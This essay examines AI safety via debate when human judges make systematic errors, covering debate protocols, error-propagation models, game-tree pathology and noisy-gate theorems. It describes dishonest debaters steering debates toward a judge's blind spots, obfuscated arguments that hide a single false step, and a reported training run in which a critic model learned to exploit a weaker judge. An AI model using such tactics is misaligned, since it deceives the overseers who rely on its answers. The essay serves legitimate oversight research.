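# How well AI safety debate tracks the truth when the human judge makes systematic errors

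## What is the judge in a debate supposed to do, and what would it mean to fail gracefully?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that people cannot check on their own. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge decides which wins, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the method in *AI safety via debate* and proved that, with a simple mathematical model in place of the human judge, the best play on both sides leads to the right answer. But human judges misread things, lose track of long arguments and lean towards what they already believe. Nobody yet knows how well the method works with such a judge, or whether it would get worse gradually or fail suddenly.

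### Two debaters and a judge

Developers of language models rely heavily on human ratings. A rater compares two outputs and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those raters pick. This works while the rater can tell good from bad. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. These raters end up rewarding code that looks right. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot readily judge it.

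Irving and colleagues explain the case for debate by starting with easier tasks. A person can show a machine how to label photographs. Hardly anyone can demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but anyone can recognise a good one. On harder tasks, a person might miss a flaw in an answer but see it once it was pointed out, so it makes sense to train a second system to point out flaws. Those criticisms may themselves be wrong and need rebutting. A debate lets this exchange continue until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge.

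In the original debate protocol (the rules by which the two systems argue and the judge decides), both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A scheme that rewarded both for seeming honest would also reward them for agreeing on a lie. The debaters can be two copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched.

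Neither debater has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. But experimenters usually assign an honest debater to defend the true answer and a dishonest debater to defend a false one, then see who wins. After training, developers can skip the debate and ask the model for its answer. Debate is therefore mainly a training method, and a model will tend to learn to exploit any habit of the judge that helps it win. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a question to test by experiment.

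### How one line of argument can stand for a whole tree

Any answer to a large question has a tree of arguments behind it, made up of claims that support the answer, smaller claims that support those, and objections at every level. Nobody could read the whole tree, so a debate follows a single path down it. The debater who defends an answer backs it with a few sub-claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, the defender backs that one with smaller sub-claims, and so on until they reach a leaf question, which the human can answer directly. Because the opponent chooses the path, it also gives evidence about the branches it skips. An opponent who knows the subject attacks the weakest branch, so a claim that survives there would probably have survived elsewhere. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur cannot assess a professional's moves but can count the score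 at the end, and one game between strong players is decent evidence of which is stronger.

The formal version of the argument comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they take to solve. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a procedure H that reads a transcript and returns true or false, in a running time that grows only as a polynomial in the length of the question. On its own, H can settle only easy problems. If one AI system can give H evidence, H can settle the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them. A reply from a second system enlarges the class again, as does each further turn. When the number of turns can grow with the question, debate with optimal play can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with modest memory and unlimited time. For example,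 two systems, Alice and Bob, might debate how many primes there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half. If her total is false, the count for one of the halves must be false too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which H tests. From this argument Irving and colleagues infer a threshold of judge performance beyond which debate is "practically limited only by capacity", meaning how able the debaters are. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

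The theorem cannot treat the judge as mistaken, because H defines the right answer. If another procedure, H′, differs from H on a few transcripts, the theorem still applies, but best play now solves the problem that H′ defines, and able debaters will find that answer just as reliably. In the prime-counting game, suppose the judge makes one mistake among the million numbers and takes 91 (7 × 13) for a prime. Alice gives the true count, and Bob gives a count that is one higher. Bob steers every round towards the interval that contains 91, and the judge rules against Alice at the end. How serious this failure is depends on whether the debate is scored by who wins or by how close the winning answer is to the truth, since the wrong debater won but the count is off by only about one part in eighty thousand.

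### The judging procedure and what each mistake does

No single paper lists the judge's duties, but the 2018 rules, together with the refinements that Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, worked out in debates between people, imply roughly this sequence:

1. Understand the claim: what the answer asserts and what would count against it.
2. Check that the sub-claims, if all of them were true, would establish the claim.
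3. Answer the leaf question.
4. Apply the rule on refuted claims: a debater who loses a claim that the argument needs has lost the argument, however good the other points are.
5. Give the verdict.

An idealised judge carries out every step correctly. An invented drug trial can illustrate what a less than ideal judge does. The question is whether the trial shows that the drug lowers mortality. It put 2,000 heart patients on the drug and 2,000 on a placebo. After two years, the investigators had recorded 150 deaths in the drug group and 200 in the placebo group. But 300 patients in the drug group left before their first follow-up visit, and nobody traced them. If one in six of those patients had died, the gap of 50 deaths would disappear, so the correct answer is that the trial does not show that the drug lowers mortality.

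The dishonest debater says yes and offers three sub-claims: the investigators assigned patients at random, the gap in deaths is too large to be due to chance, and the count of deaths covers everyone. The honest debater disputes the third. The dishonest debater replies by quoting the trial report's statement that the investigators searched the national death register for "all patients with at least one follow-up visit". The leaf question is whether that statement covers the 300 who left. An idealised judge answers no, concludes that the count of deaths is incomplete and that the other two sub-claims cannot make up for it, and names the honest debater the winner.

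Suppose the judge starts by misreading "shows that the drug lowers mortality" as meaning that fewer people died in the drug group. The missing patients then look like a quibble. Even if every later step is right, the verdict is still wrong because it answers a different question. This happened in one of the informal expert debates that Irving and Askell (2019) describe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. A layperson judging a question in theoretical computer science misunderstood it and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected a mistake that would have been easy to fix. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. But full understanding may not always be necessary. Irving and colleagues point out that someone who knows no category theory can check whether one statement about "free functors"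 follows from three others, much as one can check a syllogism that contains nonsense words, though this doesn't show that people do so reliably.

A mistake about whether the sub-claims support the answer is harder to notice. A dishonest debater might cite only the random assignment and the size of the gap. Both sub-claims are true, so if the judge accepts that together they settle the question, the honest debater has no false statement to attack. Barnes and Christiano ran into this kind of misleading argument and added a question to every round about whether the claims support the answer, which the debaters can contest like any other. This helps, but the judge can get that question wrong too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which a debater uses a word in one sense in one sub-claim and in another sense elsewhere. A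 judge who sees only leaf questions cannot catch this. Correlated evidence raises a similar difficulty. Three trials that share the same faulty register do not confirm a result independently, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that existing oversight protocols, including debate, lack a good way to aggregate such evidence.

At the leaf, the judge may skip over "with at least one follow-up visit" and answer yes. This small reading error decides the debate's outcome, because the debate reached no other leaf whose answer could outweigh it.

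The judge may also read the sentence correctly, agree that 300 patients are missing, and still give the win to the dishonest debater because a properly randomised trial with fifty fewer deaths is impressive. Irving and colleagues foresaw this temptation. The honest debater is right to ignore two of the three points, which may seem unnatural to someone trained in competitive debating, where speakers lose marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered. The rule also needs care when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, none of them essential. For such arguments, Irving and colleagues would have debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a point only if that confidence is too high, but they want experiments before anyone relies on this.

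Last, the judge may reach the right conclusion but record the wrong winner. Without such slips, if the honest debater wins with probability w, the honest advantage (the honest strategy's chance of winning minus the dishonest strategy's) is 2w − 1. If slips happen with probability p, regardless of who is right, the advantage becomes (2w − 1)(1 − 2p). At p = 5%, an advantage of 0.80 falls only to 0.72, so the honest strategy is still more likely to win.

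### Random and systematic errors, in known and unknown places

The slip in recording is harmless because it doesn't favour any particular answer. Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the judge as a human oracle, a function H that takes a question and draws an answer from a probability distribution, since the same person may answer differently on different days. Errors are random if they are occasional departures from a usually right answer, and systematic if most of the probability is on a wrong one. If a judge who gets a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time answers it eleven independent times, the majority answer is right about 92% of the time. If the judge gets it right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 8% of the time. Training works like a very long series of repetitions, which is why Buhl and colleagues expect random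 errors to average out and worry only about systematic ones. One suspected source of systematic error is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias*.

It also matters whether anyone knows where the errors are. If it is well established that lay judges overlook qualifying phrases in trial reports, a developer can send such questions to trained readers, or let debaters block them, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. Errors in unknown places leave no such remedy. The most one can do is bound their number, and Irving's post proposes the assumption that the oracle is wrong on at most a share ε of questions:

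Pr(H answers x wrongly) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ.

The judge's error rate ε therefore depends on μ, the distribution of questions over which it is measured. The natural distribution, made up of questions people ordinarily meet, can be very different from the induced distribution, made up of questions trained debaters bring to the judge. For example, a judge might err on one in a thousand ordinary questions about medical papers, always because of a buried qualification. If dishonest debaters learn to steer half of all debates to sentences with buried qualifications, the same judge has an ε of 0.1% on the natural distribution and about 50% on the induced one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the same pressure in AI research work generally, where optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

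The only experiment in the 2018 paper already has this pattern. The judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two search programs saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right label and the other for a wrong one. When the pixels were chosen at random, the network named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debate the honest side won 88.9% of games. These figures somewhat overstate debate's advantage, since the network chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. Under a harsher rule, where the liar won if the network chose any wrong digit, the honest side won 74.4%. Debate was therefore right about three times in four, even with a judge that was wrong two times in five on random pixels. With random pixels the network's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits, but in debate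 the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest side could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

Developers can observe the induced distribution by looking at what trained debaters do. Measuring ε on that distribution is harder, as a commenter on Irving's post objected, because many of the questions of interest have no independent source of true answers. A reply suggested comparing the judge with larger, more expert teams that take more time. That helps estimate ε but misses any error that the experts share with the judge.

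### When the judge is right and the debate still fails

Barnes and Christiano found another failure, which looks like judge error from outside but has a different cause. In their debates on physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could find. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is long and only a few of its steps are bad, so the honest debater can say only that something is wrong somewhere.

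Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, though nobody had found the factors when they wrote. The dishonest debater claims that it has none and splits this into two claims, that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above it, choosing X so that each is about equally likely to be false. An honest debater who could reliably identify the false half could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in a real debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They found the physics cases much harder to tell from honest reasoning.

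They also give a general recipe in logic. To defend a false claim F, a liar picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as not, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. The liar splits each of them in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false. An honest debater who has to pick one blindly will be wrong 1,023 times out of 1,024. When that happens, the judge correctly finds nothing wrong with the chosen claim, and the liar wins.

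Buhl and colleagues separate obfuscated arguments from systematic judge errors with a thought experiment in which the human judges every leaf of the fully expanded argument tree, however much work that takes. The obfuscated argument then fails because the human examines the false claim, but the judge's systematic errors all remain. More computation and abler debaters could therefore help with obfuscation, but not with a judge who misreads the sentence about the register each time it comes up.

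In practice the two are hard to tell apart. A judge cannot just distrust long arguments, since honest ones are often long too. And when an argument has many steps that must all hold, small doubts at the leaves add up. Barnes and Christiano noticed that in some of their honest arguments the judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident at a leaf to favour the right side, which they thought was probably too much to ask. If experimenters counted only wins and losses, a judge's failure there would look like plain inaccuracy. To separate the causes, they would also have to record whether the honest debater knew where the flaw was.

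### Whether people judge well enough

Irving and Askell argue that AI safety needs social scientists mainly because only experiments with people, not proofs, can establish how good people are as judges. The answer depends on the kind of question, the judge's training and what the debaters are allowed to say. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias may reach verdicts better than their own opinions. A judge who welcomes whatever supports the bias will reward debaters for feeding it, and may do worse than without a debate. If this is right, debate should work for judges above some level of ability and fail for those below it.

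Irving and Askell call this threshold model "only intuition" and name two ways it could be wrong. The range of judge ability between debate failing and working could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, used AI models as judges and report that debate beats consultancy (a single AI system arguing its case unopposed) only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. This is some evidence for a threshold in ability, though model judges may not fail where people do.

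Irving and Askell propose experiments with all-human debates, on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. The experiments test whether the *winning* strategy is honest. Debaters picked at random may lose when they lie only because they are unpractised at it, so a judge who catches their lies has shown little about how well he would judge a debater trained on thousands of verdicts.

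### Three measures that can come apart

"Debate works" can mean at least three things. Verdict accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the true answer. The honest advantage compares how well honest and dishonest strategies can each do with this judge when played well. The honesty of trained debaters is how truthful the model is after training, measured, for instance, by the share of true answers it gives when asked without a debate.

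If every debate sets one honest debater against one dishonest debater as strong as training would produce, verdict accuracy and honest advantage are equivalent, and 80% accuracy means an advantage of 0.60. This equivalence fails when the liars in the experiment are weaker than those training would produce. Average accuracy also hides how the honest advantage varies between questions. An average of 80% could come from a judge who is right 80% of the time on every question, or from one who is always right on four-fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The first judge rewards honesty on every question, but the second consistently rewards lying on a fifth of them, and a model that can tell which questions those are will learn to lie on them.

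Trained debaters can become more honest even as the judge's verdicts become less accurate. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes runs in which one model proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. The critic learned to denounce correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge increasingly gave in. This is judge exploitation, which means winning through the judge's errors. Yet the share of correct proposals kept rising, which is possible if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. If it accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones (invented figures), most of its verdicts on correct work are wrong, but a proposer still does better by being correct. The runs used a single random seed, so they are better evidence that the two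 measures can diverge than of how often they do. In contrast, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a model trained on a judge's ratings without an opponent kept gaining reward after its true accuracy had begun to fall.

### Three shapes of failure, and why the shape matters

Failure is gradual if the loss on any of these measures is roughly proportional to the judge's error rate, ε. For example, if a 1% error rate lowers accuracy by three percentage points, a 2% rate lowers it by about six. In threshold failure, performance stays nearly flat up to a critical error rate and then collapses. Failure is brittle if the collapse happens at a very small error rate, lower than any real judge could be expected to achieve. The prime-counting game is brittle when scored by who wins, since a single wrong answer among a million possible leaf questions was enough to change the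 winner, but its failure looks gradual when scored by how far the winning count is from the truth.

A curve that drops sharply when ε is measured on the natural distribution may slope gently when ε is measured on the induced one, because the sharp drop came from debaters steering towards the judge's weak spots. Averaging over questions can also make abrupt failures look gradual. If each question has its own threshold, as Irving and Askell thought possible, debate fails abruptly on every question while the average declines smoothly. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence of gradual failure unless someone has looked at the questions separately.

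Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps twelve hours and sends out something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The argument makes four claims: debate training has brought the agent close to best play; an agent close to best play makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases; continued training keeps that share from growing during use; and the setting can tolerate that many mistakes. They call such a setting low stakes. They treat every mistake as if a saboteur had chosen it, and argue that serious sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can get away with.

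Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 2,000 actions per run and that sabotage requires 50 bad ones. A 1% mistake rate gives 20 bad actions on average, which leaves some margin, while a 5% rate gives 100, which leaves none. Harm in this setting grows gradually with the agent's mistake rate by design, but nothing ensures that the link from the judge's errors to the agent's mistakes is also gradual. If it is, a rough measurement of the judge is enough. Even if ε is twice what the developer measured, the 20 bad actions become about 40, still short of 50. If the link has a threshold, the same measurement error could put the system past the critical rate, and measurements below that rate might show no sign of the danger. If the link is brittle, no human judge would be good enough, and the developer would need either a protocol that tolerates errors or some guarantee of stability, the property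 that small changes in the answers to sub-questions leave the final answer nearly unchanged.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with present techniques, and they expect good human input to be among its hardest parts. They confine the agent to technical questions about AI research, where they hope people have fewer systematic biases than on questions of value. They suggest testing judges in fields with known answers, such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other fields. They leave open what level of systematic error would be low enough. Under gradual failure, a developer could calculate that level from the number of mistakes the setting can tolerate, but under threshold failure the developer would have to find the critical error rate for the questions the debaters actually raise.

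## How does a wrong judgment spread through a branching debate?

Whether debate fails gradually or abruptly depends partly on the structure of the argument. Some true answers rest on a long series of steps that must all hold, while others would still be supported if any single step failed. We can calculate the difference with an invented model. Because the model does not come from the debate literature and has not been fitted to real debates, we can use it to illustrate how errors could spread, but not to predict anything about a particular judge.

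In the model, one debater defends a claim. In each round, the opponent picks one of two challenges and the defender picks a reply, which becomes the disputed claim in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the debate reaches a leaf of the tree of possible debates, where the judge answers a final question. The judge is wrong on a share ε of the leaves, and the errors are independent across leaves. They are systematic because the judge would give the same wrong answer every time. Both debaters can predict the judge's answer at every leaf. Let e be the probability that an honest debater loses while defending a true claim. At the leaves, e equals ε, and its value for earlier rounds can be calculated by working back one round at a time.

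### One sound reply to each challenge

In Case 1, the honest debater has a single sound reply to each challenge. The opponent wins if the judge will wrongly reject either of the two replies, so the honest debater is safe only if both hold, which has probability (1 − e)². Each round therefore turns e into

1 − (1 − e)² = 2e − e².

When the error rate e is small, each round of branching nearly doubles it. Ten rounds produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, and the honest debater wins only if the judge gets all of them right. If the judge has an independent 0.1% chance of error on each leaf, the honest debater loses with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. The prime-counting game has the same structure with twenty rounds.

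If a coin toss picked the challenge in every round, the debate would end at a random leaf and the honest debater would lose 0.1% of the time. An opponent who chooses the challenges looks for a leaf that the judge gets wrong, and there is usually at least one among the 1,024. The judge therefore errs in 64% of these debates, despite being just as accurate on a random leaf as before.

The result depends heavily on how many of the judge's errors the opponent can foresee. An opponent who could foresee only one in ten would win about 10% of these debates. If the errors were random, nobody could foresee them, and the opponent's win rate would fall back to 0.1%, because the judge answers only one leaf question per debate. Errors therefore add up over the whole tree if the opponent can foresee them, and otherwise only along the path the debate takes.

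The judge can also misjudge whether sub-claims support the claim above them, and the ten-round tree contains 1,023 such checks. If the judge is wrong on 0.1% of those too, and the opponent can end the debate by disputing any of them, the chance of losing rises to about 87%.

For any fixed number of rounds, this failure is technically gradual, since halving a very small judge error rate ε halves the loss. But the loss rises so steeply with ε that debate is brittle in practice. The honest debater's losses stay below 5% only if the judge is wrong on at most one leaf in 20,000 with ten rounds, or one in about 20 million with twenty.

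Smaller questions are easier, but in Case 1 each halving of the question has to cut the judge's error rate nearly in half just to match the accuracy of judging the undivided question directly. Suppose a judge is wrong 10% of the time on an undivided question. One round of debate improves on that only if the judge's error rate on the smaller questions is below 5.1%, and ten rounds improve on it only if the rate at the leaves is below about 0.01%.

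### Two sound replies to each challenge

Now suppose the honest debater has two sound replies to every challenge (Case 2). A challenge succeeds only if the judge will reject both, which happens with probability e², and the opponent still has two challenges to try. Each round turns e into

1 − (1 − e²)².

Each round changes the chance e of losing a true claim to 1 − (1 − e²)². For small e this is about 2e², so an error rate of 10% becomes 2% after one round. At the critical value, a round leaves e unchanged, so e = 1 − (1 − e²)². Dividing out the trivial solutions 0 and 1 gives e² + e = 1, whose positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. As rounds are added, the chance of losing a true claim shrinks towards zero if it starts below this value and grows towards one if it starts above.

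A debate also has to defeat false claims. Let f be the chance that a false claim survives when the dishonest debater defends it. The honest debater has two challenges that would expose it, and the dishonest debater has two replies to each. A challenge fails if the judge will accept at least one of the replies, with probability 1 − (1 − f)². The false claim survives if both challenges fail, so each round turns f into

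(1 − (1 − f)²)².

For small f this is about 4f². The critical value, where f stays unchanged, now satisfies f² − 3f + 1 = 0, so it is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. This is lower than the critical value for true claims because the defender speaks last in each round, and here the defender is the liar. Having the last word also mattered in Irving and colleagues' digit-recognition experiment. With six pixels and the harsher rule, the honest side won 81.5% of games when the liar moved first and 67.4% when the honest side moved first.

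Starting from a judge who is wrong on 10% of the leaves, the three formulas give:

| Rounds | True claim loses, one reply (Case 1) | True claim loses, two replies (Case 2) | False claim survives (Case 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 19% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 34% | 0.079% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 57% | 0.00013% | 0.010% |

Case 2 is threshold failure. If the same judge errs equally often on true and false claims, the lower critical value determines whether false claims get through. After ten rounds, a judge who is wrong on 35% of the leaves accepts almost no false claims, while one who is wrong on 41% accepts almost all of them. After a single round the two are hard to tell apart, accepting 33% and 42% of false claims. The share accepted would therefore rise gradually with the judge's error rate in short debates but jump sharply near the critical value in long ones.

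The 38% threshold applies to a game with two options at every turn, so it isn't a general limit on the error rate that debate can tolerate. Debates in ordinary language usually allow more ways to object and more ways to evade objections. If the opponent of a true claim has ten challenges instead of two, and the honest debater still has two replies to each, the critical value for e drops from 62% to about 10.5%. If a dishonest debater defending a false claim has ten replies to each of two challenges, the critical value for f drops from 38% to about 1%.

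Some challenges may have two sound replies and others only one. Small errors then shrink from round to round only if more than half of the challenges have two. Even with two sound replies, the honest debater needs to know which one the judge will accept. If the debater picks blindly against an opponent who knows the judge's weaknesses, small errors again roughly double in each of the first few rounds. Irving and Askell described an expert debate on theoretical computer science that the honest side lost because it didn't know which reply the judge would accept.

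### When the replies share a weakness

The e² in Case 2 assumes that the judge's errors on the two replies are independent, which is doubtful when the errors are systematic. In the drug trial, the honest debater could answer the claim that the count of deaths is complete by quoting the phrase "with at least one follow-up visit", or by pointing to a footnote that restricts the results table to "patients evaluated". Both replies are sound, but a judge who skips qualifying phrases will reject both. The chance that the judge rejects both is then e instead of e², which reduces Case 2 to Case 1. Likewise, if the honest debater's two challenges to a false claim fail together, f nearly doubles in each round.

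A reply that the judge can check by subtraction would help the honest debater more here, such as pointing out that the trial assigned 2,000 patients to the drug but the results table covers 1,700. A judge who reads carelessly may still subtract correctly. Replies protect the honest debater when they call for different kinds of judgment, and a long list of replies can have very little of this variety.

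The damage again depends on how often the honest debater's only available replies share a weakness. If this happens in half or more of the challenges, even small errors grow. If a quarter of the honest debater's pairs of challenges share a weakness, the critical value for false claims falls from 38% to about 24%. A fairly small amount of correlation therefore lowers the threshold without eliminating it, and the new threshold can't be determined from the judge's average error rate alone.

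Correlation between different challenges, by contrast, helps the honest debater in Case 1, who needs the judge to judge every leaf correctly. Suppose the 1,024 leaves fall into 16 groups of 64, and the judge gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. With an error rate of 0.1%, the honest debater loses about 1.6% of debates, compared with 64% if errors were independent. In the extreme case, where the judge has a single misconception, the honest debater loses only the debates that depend on it.

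The clumping of the judge's errors offers this protection while the tree is fixed, but real debaters build the tree as they go. A dishonest debater who has learned that the judge misreads sentences about registers can bring a register into a debate that didn't need one. Clumping then stops helping, because the debater can steer toward the claims the judge gets wrong from almost any point in the tree. The extent to which trained debaters can do this is an empirical question that can't be answered with a recursion.

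### The same arithmetic in game-playing programs

Researchers on game-playing programs ran into this problem around 1980. A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it looks some number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards by minimax, which assumes that each side always picks its best move. Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found games in which searching deeper made play worse, an effect known as game-tree pathology. Nearly everyone had expected deeper search to help generally, because it had made chess and checkers programs stronger.

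Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, used a game somewhat like a debate. Each square of a board is randomly marked as a win or a loss. The players take turns cutting the board in two and discarding one part, until a single square decides the game. The program estimated a position by the share of remaining squares that favoured a player. With twelve moves left and a choice between one winning and one losing move, it chose correctly 63.3% of the time when it looked one move ahead, but only 51.7% when it looked ten moves ahead. In a second version, Nau built the board so that neighbouring positions had similar strength, as they usually do in chess. In that version, looking further ahead raised accuracy from 91.3% to 98.8%.

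The golden-ratio numbers of Case 2 come from the same literature. Lim and Lee (2006), in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, restate Judea Pearl's 1984 model, in which every position has two moves and the program misjudges some of the final positions. In a lopsided tree, one side becomes almost certain to have a forced win as the height grows. Errors then disappear with height if their initial rate is below 0.618 or 0.382, depending on their direction, and come to dominate if it is above that value. In an exactly balanced tree, both kinds of error become more common with height, however rare they are at first.

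The difference depends on how often a winning position has more than one winning move. In the balanced tree, a position is a win for the player to move with probability 0.618, and about 76% of those winning positions have only one winning move. At least half would need a second to keep small errors from growing, so the errors grow by about half with every pair of moves. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* reports that error in such two-valued models converges to 0.5, "rendering minimax useless". For debate, the main concern would be close questions, where the true answer has only one winning line of argument on most turns.

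Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, identify where searching ahead increases error. Let e be the probability of misjudging a position. When a player has two winning moves, a one-move search is wrong with probability e². When both moves lose, it is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − e)², since misjudging either move makes the position look winnable. They argue that any game both sides can win contains some positions of the second kind. They propose tracking the likely error alongside the value and stopping the search where looking another move ahead would increase that error. If the judge's error rates were known, a debate could in principle also stop at a claim the judge can assess better than its parts.

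Most real games escape the pathology overall. In a study of endgames that Zuckerman and colleagues review, between 5.5% and 9.2% of chess positions were pathological, though the African game of Kalah showed the effect throughout when players had enough moves to choose from. Researchers have proposed several reasons, and they transfer to debate unequally:

- **Similar neighbours.** Nau's second game suggests that deeper search is safe when nearby positions tend to be strong or weak together. Well-supported answers may be like this, with most objections failing by a wide margin. An answer that hangs on one overlooked footnote is not.
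- **Early endings.** *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that the effect disappears if enough positions end the game outright. In a debate, the counterpart is a sub-claim that the judge can settle at once and almost without error. In Case 1, small errors stop growing if more than half of the branches end that way.
- **Shared bias.** Zuckerman and colleagues describe work on a chess endgame in which deeper search made the estimates less accurate but the choice of move better. The estimates were all off in the same direction, so their order survived. A judge who is equally credulous towards both debaters may do little harm for the same reason. One who is credulous only towards what he already believes gets no such help.

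Pearl (1981), in *Heuristic Search Theory*, argued in effect that minimax treats estimates as facts, computing best play from them when it should estimate the result of best play. Nau tested Pearl's proposed repair, which treats each estimate as a probability of winning and combines the probabilities up the tree. In the game with twelve moves left, it was right 68.4% of the time at depth ten, against 51.7% for minimax, though it won only slightly more games overall. Debate can't use this repair directly, because the program looks at every position on its search frontier, whereas the judge sees only one leaf and has no other answers to combine it with.

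Nau reports Pearl's finding that, for one class of games, searching deeper helps only if the error of the estimates falls by more than half with each extra move. Nearly the same requirement applies to the judge in Case 1. The questions have to become easier quickly as the debate moves down the tree, at least wherever the argument has no backup.

### Computing with unreliable parts

Engineers faced a version of this problem even earlier, when computers ran on unreliable parts. In 1956 John von Neumann found that a machine could compute reliably even if each of its gates, the small components that combine bits, sometimes gave the wrong output, provided the designer built in redundancy. The website of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic systems, describes one of his schemes, which runs every signal through a bundle of wires and adds a restorative stage that brings a mostly correct bundle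 closer to full agreement. According to Unger, von Neumann showed that gates taking a majority of three inputs are enough for reliable computation if each fails independently with probability below 0.73%.

Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found the exact noise limit for formulas built from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Reliable computation is possible if each gate fails with probability below (3 − √7)/4, about 8.856%, and impossible above it. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, showed that formulas built from any other two-input gates have no higher limit.

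The result relies on a circuit with the same structure as Case 2. Evans and Pippenger arrange three NAND gates in a small tree with four inputs that should all carry the same bit. With perfect gates, the output would be wrong with probability 1 − (1 − e²)² for one value of the bit and (1 − (1 − f)²)² for the other. Repeating the arrangement reduces errors, as rounds of debate do in the model.

But their limit is far below 38%, because the gates that correct errors fail too. The debate model's limit also falls if the judge can err above the leaves, by misreading how the sub-claims bear on a claim. Suppose such a misreading reverses the result of each round with a fixed probability, and the judge is wrong at the leaves with the same probability. Extra rounds cannot bring a false claim's chance of surviving below that probability, because the judge can err again in each one. With a 5% error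 rate, that chance settles at about 6%, however long the debate. With a 15% error rate, it passes 50% by the tenth round.

Evans and Pippenger also found that the number of repetitions needed for correction grows without bound as the failure rate approaches the limit. A judge whose error rate is just below the limit might need debates too long to be practical.

These theorems also rely on other assumptions that fit human judges poorly. One is that gates fail independently, and another is that engineers can add spare gates anywhere, whereas an honest debater cannot add a second sound reply if none exists. A third is that all gates are equally unreliable. Unger (2010) points out that a manufacturer who can only make unreliable gates would have to make them unreliable "in a reliable way". The tightest constructions depend on errors cancelling at a known rate, so a gate that fails less often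 than expected can make the output worse. A human judge's error rate varies with the kind of question, and the opponent chooses which kind the judge has to answer.

Random errors are less of a problem for a debate than for a circuit. A circuit uses every gate, so a random failure anywhere can spoil the result. A ten-round debate uses the judge only about eleven times, so if the judge errs at random 0.1% of the time, the honest debater loses only about 1.1% of debates as a result. Von Neumann's kind of redundancy therefore addresses errors that debate already handles fairly well. When the judge's mistakes are fixed and the opponent knows them, redundancy works only if the spare replies rely on something the judge does differently.

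## What do the existing theorems promise when the judge is wrong?

The 2018 theorem defined the right answer by the judge's procedure. Most later theorems about debate define it by the output of a long computation that consults people, and prove that a debate can reach that output with far less work. If people's answers are wrong, we need to know how those mistakes affect the computation.

### The full computation and its shortcut

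In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving calls this computation the verifier machine M, a fixed procedure that breaks a question into parts, asks the human oracle H about the small parts, and combines the answers. M(H) is the output when the answers come from H. Nobody could run M in full because it might need millions of human answers, but the output should be safe to act on if somebody did. Debate is a way to get that output while asking people very few questions. M also specifies how judging works, including whether the procedure weighs counterarguments, when it consults a person, and how developers train the judges.

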